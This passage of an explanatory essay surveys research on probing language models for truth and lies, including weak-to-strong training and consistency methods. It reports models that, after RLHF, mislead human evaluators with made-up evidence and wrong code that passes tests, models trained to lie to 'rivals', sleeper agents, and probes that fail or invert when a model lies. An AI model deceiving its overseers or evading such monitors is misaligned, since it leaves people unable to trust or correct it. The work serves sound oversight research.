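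In a more extreme test, they finetuned models on questions that ended with the supervisor's opinion, written as "I think this is correct" or "incorrect", and a request for the model's own view. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The firm's engineers will not append their opinions to every claim, but a capable system may be able to infer them. This test shows the limiting case, in which the model is told the opinions directly.

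Standard remedies for noisy labels did little. A loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels did no better than the ordinary one. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Such a filter would also keep confident mistakes, such as those of an engineer who is sure that two backups never fail together.

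### Rewarding the student for trusting itself

The method that helped most on the language datasets was an added confidence loss, which rewards the student for holding to its own answer. Normally the student's target for each question is the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, the target becomes

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, Burns and colleagues increased α, the weight on the student's own rounded answer, from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. The student's answer rounds to 1, so with α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The supervisor's label alone would pull the student from 90% towards 20%, but this target pulls it only towards 80%, so it can keep answering "true". Burns and colleagues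 adjusted the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as true, which stops the student from giving the same answer to everything.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the two models were closer in size, the method did slightly worse than plain finetuning.

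The confidence loss reinforces the answers the student already tends to give, so it helps only if those answers tend to be true. If a probe starts out following the supervisor's belief, its answers agree with the labels, and the confidence loss reinforces the mistake. In the test with the stated opinions, the method recovered only about 5% of the gap on average, although it recovered more on a few datasets.

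### What theory requires of the mistakes

Several mathematical analyses since 2023 explain when a student outperforms its supervisor. They model learning differently, but each relies on an assumption about the supervisor's mistakes that can fail when those mistakes come from a consistent false belief.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give every example a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and call a student robust if it mostly gives neighbours the same answer. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, a robust student cannot fit the wrong label without contradicting correct ones. Training the student to fit the labels as a whole therefore moves it towards the correct answers.

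A number c expresses how well the correct labels reach the mislabelled examples. Roughly, any sizeable share of the correctly labelled examples must have at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones as neighbours. For a perfectly robust student, and under some further conditions, one of their theorems then gives

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is now the supervisor's error rate and d is how often the student disagrees with the labels. If both are 20%, the guarantee is a useless 40% for c = 0. For c = 1 it is 10%, half the supervisor's error rate.

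Lang and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier on the representations of film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if less often. It gave no label when the counts were equal. Among negative reviews that the rule labelled, c was about 0.85, and the student cut the error rate from 11% to 4%. Among positive ones, c was about 0.50, and the student did no better than the rule, with an error rate of 35% compared with the rule's 33%. On reviews the rule did not label, the student was well above chance, with error rates of 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. These figures are for the worst of five training runs.

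Paraphrasing can easily avoid the rule's mistakes. A negative review that says "incredible" gets the wrong label, but a version using another word may not. The engineers, however, would mislabel every paraphrase of their mistaken claim about backups, so the mislabelled statements would mostly have one another as neighbours, and c would be small. Lang and colleagues' guarantee allows mistakes that are completely predictable, but it fails when mislabelled statements lack correctly labelled neighbours. Unlabelled questions also need labelled neighbours, and the claims in a three-hundred-page argument may have few among textbook statements.

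Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a more surprising result, and they point out that it applies to linear probes under suitable conditions. In their model, the supervisor's labels are barely better than guessing, and the student fits every one of them exactly. It can still approach perfect accuracy as the problem grows, if it has enough of these labels. They split the student's direction into a part that follows the truth and a part that doesn't. If λ is the ratio of the first to the second, the student's accuracy is

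1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

This is 53% for λ = 0.1, 75% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 10. The ratio becomes large because truth is one of a few directions that the student's activations represent strongly, while most of the supervisor's error is spread thinly over thousands of weak directions.

If the activations prominently represent a supervisor's belief, that belief would not be spread thinly across them. Wu and Sahai expect, but do not prove, that a student with enough labels will imitate the supervisor if the supervisor's mistaken direction is moderately prominent in the student's activations. They expect the same when there are far more labels than numbers in each activation vector. A firm that fits a probe on 50,000 labels, with 4,096 numbers in each vector, would be in this second situation, so collecting more labels could make the probe worse at correcting its supervisors' mistakes.

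Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study where the student starts. They represent pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, as finding the direction along which the data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the truth, and the supervisor's systematic bias is small enough, further training brings the student closer. Their bound on the remaining squared distance from the truth approaches

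7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here φ is the supervisor's systematic bias, μ measures how strongly training pulls towards the truth, and δ and G describe the step size and the random noise. Smaller steps reduce the first term. Only a less biased supervisor reduces the second, however many labels the student gets. If the supervisor's belief is prominent, it could break both assumptions at once, by making φ large and by being the direction that pretraining finds.

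Yao and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers on 471 pretraining checkpoints of two open models, using preference labels from smaller models. The classifiers failed on the earliest checkpoints, improved as pretraining went on, then levelled off. For one model on one dataset, how well a linear probe could read the target predicted about 90% of the variation in the classifiers' success. These results support using probes on well-trained models, although the labels concerned harmlessness, not truth.

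Long training undoes some of the benefit in these models as well. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, the student's error first dropped below the supervisor's and later rose slowly back towards it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same for a small neural network with plentiful data. The network could reach almost zero error while its predictions still differed from many of the labels, but it lost this advantage when training continued until it fitted every label.

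One might instead look for the wrong labels after training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) does this by examining which of the network's parameters each example would change. In one set of tests, this method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, even after the network had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels. Mistakes that follow a simple rule may be harder to find this way, because the network can fit them all with the same parameters, so no single mistake stands out.

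### Labels that can be trusted only on some cases

The firm could avoid some wrong labels by using only cases its engineers fully understand. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets to test this strategy. Each example includes several measurements meant to show whether a good outcome occurred. The measurements are always right on a trusted set of simple examples, but on a larger untrusted set they can all be positive even when the outcome did not occur. The researchers call an example whose measurements are all positive a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

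One dataset turns the guarded diamond into short Python programs. The vault is a list containing a diamond object, and later lines add, remove or replace items. The measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In a fake positive, the program might remove the diamond, leave a rock of equal hardness and rewrite the other two checks. The other datasets contain stories about an AI system that must satisfy an auditor, texts altered according to a list of conditions, and programming solutions checked by test cases.

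Roger and colleagues first finetuned a language model to predict the measurements, so its activations were certain to contain a direction for what the measurements would show. They then tried to find the direction for the real outcome, without any correct labels from the untrusted set. The simplest method fits a probe on the trusted set, where the two coincide. The others use the untrusted examples as well:

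| Method | What the probe learns |
|---|---|
| Evidence of tampering | To recognise examples whose measurements contradict one another |
| Dirtiness | To tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes look least like the trusted examples |
| Concept erasure | To predict the outcome on the trusted set after the researchers have removed the measurement direction from the activations |

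For concept erasure, they take the difference between the mean activation of untrusted examples with all-positive measurements and that of the rest, scale it to a unit vector n, and replace each activation h with h − (h · n)n. A probe then cannot succeed by reading the measurements along n.

They scored each method by its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. The measurements are positive in both cases, so a probe that reads only the measurements scores about 0.5. A probe that mixes truth and measurement can still score well, because the measurement part raises its outputs for real and fake positives equally and does not change their order. A good AUROC therefore does not show that the probe ignores what the supervisors would see.

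On the stories, the probe fitted only on the trusted set scored clearly below 0.5. It had learned some feature that separated good outcomes from bad ones in simple stories but ranked them in the wrong order in harder ones. The other three probing methods all beat the simple baselines there, and evidence of tampering did best, but none came close to a probe fitted on correct labels. Several methods also improved on the baselines for the diamond programs. On the programming solutions, the most realistic of the four tasks, no method made a significant difference, partly because the model was poor at predicting the measurements and the outcomes.

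The success of the tampering probe suggests that if the firm has several independent checks of each claim, it could learn from the cases where they disagree, even when nobody knows which check is right. This works less well if all the checks share a blind spot. For example, engineers who all overlook shared power supplies will rarely disagree about them.

### Systems that learn which mistakes people make

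In the experiments so far, the supervisor's error rate does not depend on the system under test. But training a system on people's approval can make them err more often when they judge its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly.

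They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge whether outputs were correct, allowing 3 minutes per answer and 10 per program. The table compares people's judgements of outputs from the models before and after RLHF.

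| Task and source of the reward | Approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

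The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After RLHF, their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. If the errors were equally common among right and wrong answers, 1 − 2e would be −0.17, and a difference-in-means probe fitted on the evaluators' labels would point away from the truth. The firm should therefore avoid fitting its probe on engineers' quick verdicts about the system's own arguments. Textbook statements are safer because no training process has selected them for being persuasive. The evaluators worked under time limits, and people with hours to spend would presumably make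 fewer mistakes.

Wen and colleagues then tried to catch the wrong programs with a probe. They adapted a method that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe was fitted to only two short exchanges. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. On the sleeper agent, the probe detected flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993. On the model after RLHF, it was little better than guessing, even though Wen and colleagues tried many settings and reported the best result.

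This is a reason not to rely on tests with deliberately corrupted models, such as the quirky models trained to follow Bob. It is weaker evidence against truth probes, because the fitting data included nothing about whether a program was correct. The model also may not have known that its programs were wrong. A second probe, fitted on correctly labelled programs, could have helped to check this.

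## Probes fitted where the truth and the expected answer coincide

Even if all the engineers' labels were correct, premise 4 could still fail. The textbook statements all come from settings in which the AI system is supposed to answer truthfully, so correct labels match both the truth and the expected answer. A probe fitted on those labels may track the expected answer instead of the truth, and its errors would appear only in settings where the two differ.

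### A game with allies and rivals

In Jayabahu's game, a model should tell allies a secret bit and tell rivals the opposite, so the researcher can control when the truth and the expected answer differ. The prompt gives the model the bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit.

In the main version, the model answers with a letter, and the prompt supplies a new code in every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1. If the model answered with digits, each answer would always be the same token, and a probe might succeed just by detecting which token comes next. Because the codes change, the letter is almost unrelated to the answer.

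| | Asked by an ally | Asked by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game requires | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for that answer | K | L |

Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning. Under the original rewards, they gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying to an ally. They gained 1.5 points for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. Other models had no such training but had an instruction in their prompt to lie to rivals. Jayabahu then fitted a logistic-regression probe at each layer, using the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

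In every ally trial, the secret bit equals the required answer. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two possible targets perfect aliasing. A truth probe fitted to the secret bit on ally trials would have the same training activations and labels as a probe fitted to the required answer, so the two would end up with the same weights.

### Why one probe's two AUROCs sum to one

Suppose the two researchers test their shared probe on rival trials, one scoring it against the secret bit and the other against the required answer. Each AUROC is the fraction of pairs that the probe orders correctly, so it is enough to consider one pair of rival trials, one with bit 1 and one with bit 0.

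If the probe gives the bit-1 trial the higher score, the pair is in the right order for the secret bit. The required answers in these two trials are 0 and 1, so the same pair is in the wrong order for the required answer. If the bit-0 trial scores higher, the pair is wrong for the secret bit and right for the required answer. A tie counts as half for each. Every pair therefore contributes exactly 1 to the two counts together, and

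AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

When the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, a probe with an AUROC of 0.01 for truth has an AUROC of 0.99 for the required answer. This is arithmetic, not an experimental finding, and it holds for any model, layer or probe. A very low AUROC on a deceptive model therefore does not by itself show that training taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it, because the probe may never have tracked truth.

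### Adding rivals to the fitting data

Jayabahu compared probes fitted only on allies with probes fitted on allies and rivals together, always using the secret bit as the label. The table gives their final-layer AUROCs for the truth on held-out rival trials.

| Model and training | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
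| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, one answer for all rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, one answer for all rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the top four rows, the ally-fitted probe ranks the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, even though a linear probe can still read the secret bit from the same activations. A monitor that relied on the ally-fitted probe would be most misleading when the model was lying.

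The models in the bottom two rows never learned to lie to rivals. They gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so they were right about half the time. Their probes fitted on allies mostly tracked the truth, even though the fitting labels had the same ambiguity. When two targets have identical labels, which one a probe follows depends on how the model represents them, and a good score on allies gives no information about that.

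Reversing the scores of a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 makes it almost perfect on rivals, but it would then fail on allies. The probe fitted on both groups is not just the ally-fitted probe reversed. In four of the reward-trained models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59, whereas reversal would give −1. But Jayabahu did not keep the scores on held-out allies, so it is unconfirmed whether a single probe worked for both roles.

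The probes fitted on both groups also had about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted ones. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the reversal, because a poorly estimated probe would score near 0.5, not near 0. A bigger practical problem is that fitting on both groups requires trials in which the model lies and someone knows the truth, and a firm that has never caught its system lying may not have any.

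### Refitted and frozen probes

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between versions of a system. Suppose the firm fits a new probe on truthful examples each time it changes its system's prompt. If the score on some test set falls, the activations may have changed, or the new probe may have learned a different target.

Jayabahu separated these explanations by giving the same Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals. Jayabahu fitted a probe on the allies of one version and applied it, frozen, to the other 14, then also refitted a probe on the allies of each version. On rivals, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

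In the most extreme case, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The usual check on held-out data cannot distinguish the two probes, because the truth and the expected answer coincide in the held-out ally trials just as they do in the ones used for fitting. How often the model lied did not explain the refitted probes' scores. Under two of the instructions it lied to about 80% of rivals, but the refitted probe scored 0.998 under one and 0.080 under the other.

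Frozen probes sometimes do worse than refitted ones. Jayabahu also applied probes fitted on both roles in the original game, without refitting them, to a version in which the model has to work out the bit. In one model their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A firm that tracks its system over time should therefore report results from both frozen and refitted probes, as Jayabahu recommends, and be cautious when they disagree.

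### A bit the model has to work out

The game's main weakness is that the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe could reach 1.000 by reading a copy of the bit that the model has carried over from the prompt. The firm's prompt will not contain the answer to the power grid question.

In Jayabahu's harder version, a prompt might give queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and set the bit to 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is 0 in this case. The rule uses "more" in some prompts and "fewer" in others, so the model needs both the rule and the quantities. With an instructed Gemma-2-9B, probes fitted on both roles were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. They could read the stated bit by layer 4, so the delay suggests that they were reading an answer the model had computed rather than a copy. A probe fitted on two of the task's four wordings also worked on the other two, with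 AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 on.

The reversal was much weaker in this version. In the Gemma run where Jayabahu reports both kinds of probe, the model lied to rivals only 55% of the time and answered allies correctly 73% of the time. The ally-fitted probe scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across the sampled layers. All three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed, so nobody has yet shown the original game's near-zero scores on a question that requires inference.

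This run also shows a limit of reading an early layer, which helped with the quirky models trained to follow Alice or Bob. In the original game, ally-fitted probes tracked the truth in the middle layers but reversed in later ones. With the inferred bit, they did not work well at any sampled layer, even those where a probe fitted on both roles was perfect. When questions are harder, there may be fewer layers where the model has worked out the answer but its upcoming output doesn't yet affect the activations. However, the sampled layers were up to eight apart, so Jayabahu could have missed a narrow range where the ally-fitted probe worked.

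Another test shows that a probe can learn a rival target even when no lying is involved. Jayabahu fitted a probe using only the rule with "more", under which the bit is always 1 when P is the longer queue. When the rule changed to "fewer", the AUROC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, because the probe had learned which queue was longer. At layer 28 the AUROC was 0.94.

### Labels that record an instruction

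Researchers also fit deception probes on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to lie, and use the instruction as the label. Such a probe might track the instruction instead of the lie. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree on questions where the deceptive prompt calls for a falsehood:

agreement = ½ [(1 − h) + d]

Here h is the share of lies under the honest prompt and d is the share under the deceptive one. A model that always obeys has h = 0 and d = 1, so agreement is 100% and the labels cannot separate the two targets. In one test of Gemma-2-9B, h was 0 and d was 0.89, which gives 94.5% agreement.

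The remaining disagreements show whether the probe detects lies. Jayabahu fitted such probes on four wordings of the instructions and tested them on a fifth. The test used only prompts that told the model to lie, and checked whether the probe's score was higher when the model obeyed. Two of the five wordings had enough disobedience to test. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, whereas a probe that detected lying would have had a high AUROC on both.

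### Five kinds of truth and what users expect

The game is artificial, with single-letter answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested whether probes fitted on a wider range of statements still work when the truth differs from what a user wants to hear. They began with five kinds of truth.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
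| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

As noted earlier, probes fitted on any one of these kinds worked on the other four in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but did poorly on sycophantic lying.

For sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert and the answer that expert preferred. In the lying examples, the expert preferred a different answer and the model switched to it. In the honest examples, the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot distinguish lying from honesty by detecting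 agreement. The model switched on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when it was confident.

The label in this test shows whether the model departed from its earlier answer, which might have been wrong. The researchers repeated the test using only questions the model had originally answered correctly, and the results were effectively the same.

They also built a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. They label true statements in this dataset as lies, because the user expects false ones. With these labels, a probe that tracked only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and a probe that tracked only whether the model did what the user expected would have one near 1.

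Probes fitted on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both the pretence and sycophancy datasets. So in the pretence, they did not consistently follow either literal truth or the user's expectation. In the sycophancy dataset, they mostly failed to distinguish keeping an answer from abandoning it to please an expert.

The probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on every one, which required it to classify true statements in the pretence examples as lies. It therefore tracks something closer to honesty in context than to literal truth. A firm that wants to know whether a claim is true should label its pretence examples by literal truth instead.

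### Directions of different generality

Ying and colleagues explain these results by proposing that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for nearly all kinds of statement while others work for only one. A probe fitted on one kind of statement can mix general and specific directions, because both predict the labels it was trained on.

To test this, they fitted a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe on what was left, and so on. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on an insider-trading scenario. After they removed the shared directions, probes fitted on a single kind of statement still worked well on that kind but were close to chance on the others. This supports the claim that general and specific directions coexist.

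Where the sycophancy direction lies relative to the others seems to depend on training. Probes fitted on four ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which were trained only to predict text, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the researchers penalized large weights more strongly. If training on human approval causes this separation, a probe fitted on textbook statements would miss more sycophantic errors in a system that had more of that training.

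*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes that sycophancy and other falsehoods rely on distinct mechanisms. It reports that a probe in a Gemma model transfers to sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.83 when it uses only a part of activation space that both share. This makes a shared signal more plausible, but finding that part requires examples of sycophancy as well as ordinary falsehoods.

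### A similarity measure that accounts for variation

Ordinary cosine similarity poorly predicts whether a probe will transfer. Ying and colleagues found values near zero for most pairs of probes, including the definitional and empirical probes, even though the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have very different weights along the other directions and still rank statements the same way.

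Their alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. For probe directions u and v it is

uᵀΣv / √((uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv))

where Σ now describes how the test activations vary together. Suppose the activations have two independent components with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the two probes are (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine similarity is

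(1 − 100) / (1 + 100) ≈ −0.98

which makes them look like opposites. With the variances included, it becomes

(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.98

The two probes will rank statements almost identically, because the statements vary very little along the component on which the probes disagree. Across the pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

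This result weakens Azizian and colleagues' claim that truth directions are orthogonal across tasks, because that claim relied on ordinary cosines. It does not weaken their finding that the probes often transferred poorly. The firm also cannot use the new measure to predict how its probe will do on the grid, because it would first need to fit a second probe on labelled claims about the grid.

### What people used to believe

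A user's opinion appears in the prompt, but the beliefs of the firm's engineers usually won't. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides some evidence about beliefs that a model can learn only from its training. For each of 15 historical figures, the study uses 120 falsehoods that the person would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For example, Charles Darwin would probably have believed that a luminiferous aether transmits light.

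A linear probe separated the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy. Since all of them are false, the probe could not have separated them by truth value. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, which the researchers take as evidence that endorsement and truth are distinct.

The cosine is weak evidence, because definitional and empirical truth probes can also have cosines near zero and still transfer almost perfectly. The truth probe's average scores are more informative:

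| Statements | Average truth-probe score |
|---|---|
| True today and accepted at the time | +0.41 |
| False today but believed at the time | −1.10 |
| False today and rejected at the time | −0.97 |

Falsehoods that people of the period believed scored slightly lower than falsehoods they rejected. They would have scored much higher if the truth probe followed the beliefs of the period. This is encouraging for truth probes, and it shows that a model can represent something related to what a group of people believed without that feature dominating a probe fitted on simple facts.

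The belief probe may have been detecting a type of falsehood instead of belief. The prompt for generating the believed statements specified superseded theories and misconceptions of the time, while the prompt for the rejected ones also specified invented historical events. The two sets of statements could therefore differ in ways unrelated to who believed them.

The separation was less clean when the model played one of the characters. Prompting the model with a description of the character raised the truth-probe scores of falsehoods the character believed, relative to falsehoods the character rejected, for all 15 characters. Finetuning on answers in the character's voice had a similar effect. The change was too small to make the believed falsehoods look true: on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), they averaged 0.43 after finetuning, compared with 0.86 for true statements the character would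 have accepted.

After longer character training, modern truths that the character's contemporaries would have rejected also scored lower on a probe refitted to the trained model, but not on the original probe. The truth direction had rotated far from the original (average cosine similarity 0.40), so the two probes lead to different conclusions. The trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, which favours the refitted probe's result in this case.

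### Answers the model itself judges correct

A probe fitted to correctness labels may also learn the model's own judgement, which usually agrees with them. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two by looking at cases where the model is confident and wrong. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each mathematics or film question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept only pairs in which the model was confident about both judgements.

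| | The model endorses the answer | The model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Truth and judgement agree | Truth and judgement disagree |
| Wrong answer | Truth and judgement disagree | Truth and judgement agree |

Lu then fitted difference-in-means probes to separate right answers from wrong ones, using the activation at the end of each answer, before the model was asked to judge it. The labels were correct and did not use the model's judgement. Lu tested the mathematics probes on film questions and the film probes on mathematics questions, using only answers that the model misjudged. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The AUROCs for this reversed order ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

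The earlier calculation with a and b explains this if b stands for the effect of the model's judgement. Lu derives the same kind of formula.

One remedy is to give the disagreements more weight. Lu computed the average difference between right and wrong answers separately for endorsed and rejected answers, then averaged the two differences. In a simple additive model of the activations, this cancels the effect of the judgement. The resulting direction still ranked the disagreements in the wrong order in all eight transfers between subjects, with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441 for correctness, and in seven of eight tests on new questions from the same subject. A direction fitted to the model's judgement transferred in all eight cases, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The difference between the two directions remained after Lu controlled for the length of the answer and how likely the model was to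 produce it.

These results are limited evidence against truth probes, because Lu deliberately selected cases in which the model confidently misjudges its own answer. A probe that read the model's judgement perfectly would get every one of them wrong. The activations may not contain a better judgement, in which case premise 1 fails and no choice of fitting data would help. Lu also notes that the model's later yes-or-no answer might reflect commitment to its earlier answer as well as an assessment of it. Because of how Lu selected the cases, the results do not show how common confident misjudgements are in ordinary use.

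### Borrowing disagreements from checkable questions

Where the activations do contain the truth, the remedy is to fit the probe on examples where truth and its rival disagree. The number of such examples matters, as another version of the calculation with a and b shows. Suppose every label is correct and the rival feature disagrees with the truth on a fraction q of both the true and the false statements. Difference-in-means then gives

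w = (2a, 2(1 − 2q)b)

and a true statement on which the rival disagrees scores 2a² − 2(1 − 2q)b². With a = 1 and b = 2, so that the rival feature is twice as strong as truth, the scores are:

| Share of fitting data on which the rival disagrees | Score of the true statement |
|---|---|
| 0% | −6.0 |
| 2% | −5.7 |
| 25% | −2.0 |
| 37.5% | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.0 |

In the invented example, a colleague corrected the engineers' 20 mistakes among 1,000 statements, which is the 2% row. The corrected labels fit the truth direction better, but a difference-in-means probe hardly changes. To change it more, the firm would have to collect many more disagreements or weight the existing 20 much more heavily. Logistic regression with a very small penalty needs fewer disagreements in this toy case, since only the truth axis separates all the examples. But with thousands of numbers in each activation, the regression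 might fit 20 exceptions using features unrelated to truth.

For some rivals, the firm can use questions its engineers can already check to create as many cases as it likes where the rival and the truth disagree. It can tell the system to answer textbook questions falsely, or add a user who is confidently wrong. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does this on a large scale with pairs of true and false versions of the same fact. A user asserts either the true or the false version, and the assistant gives the same reply to both, such as "Yes, that's right". Only the truth of the user's claim differs, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting agreement. However, the replies are fixed in advance, and a model may process an inserted reply differently from one it generates itself.

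Whether these disagreements help on other questions depends on how similar the questions are. Jayabahu's probes carried over to new wordings of the same comparison, but a probe fitted on both allies and rivals with a stated bit could still fail when the model had to infer the bit. Ying and colleagues found that varied but ordinary truths did not adequately prepare a probe for sycophancy, and they warn that no dataset can be guaranteed to cover new kinds of deception. The firm should therefore create its disagreements on questions as close as possible to the claims in the three-hundred-page argument, including questions that take several steps to answer.

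Cases where the engineers' own beliefs are wrong are much harder to obtain. If the engineers are wrong about 2% of textbook statements, the firm needs about 1,250 statements to find 25 such cases, and someone else has to recognise them. Outdated engineering beliefs would be easier to collect, but later texts explain why they were wrong, so the system has probably learned the correction along with the mistake. No such texts exist for a mistake that the whole profession still makes.

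A closer substitute would be statements that junior engineers get wrong and senior engineers get right. The firm could fit a probe on these and then test it on old questions that the senior engineers got wrong, where a later experiment or failure revealed the answer. Success would show that a probe that learns to ignore one group's mistakes can also ignore those of a better-informed group. The firm would have to make sure that its system's training data did not describe those experiments or failures.

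## Finding truth without labels on the hard questions

The firm cannot label the claims in the three-hundred-page argument, but it can run them through its system as often as it likes. Several methods use consistency to search for truth without labels. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and the true answers to related questions should not contradict one another. If consistency were enough to pick out the truth, the firm could fit a probe directly on the hard questions, and its engineers' mistakes would never enter the fitting data.

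### Contrast-consistent search

In their 2022 work on contrast pairs, Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search. After the usual subtraction of the average "Yes" and "No" activations, a linear probe turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. The fitting procedure searches for the probe with the lowest average value of

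(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is near zero only when at least one of the probabilities is near zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
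| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The method needs both losses because a probe could minimize the consistency loss alone by giving every text a probability of 0.5, and the confidence loss alone by classifying both texts as false every time. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and outputs "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. The method can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also suggest using conjunctions. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the group that these joined statements fall into must be the false one. The firm can choose between the two options more easily, using a few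 textbook labels. This fails if the direction reverses between the textbook and the argument, as it did for Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes when a rival asked.

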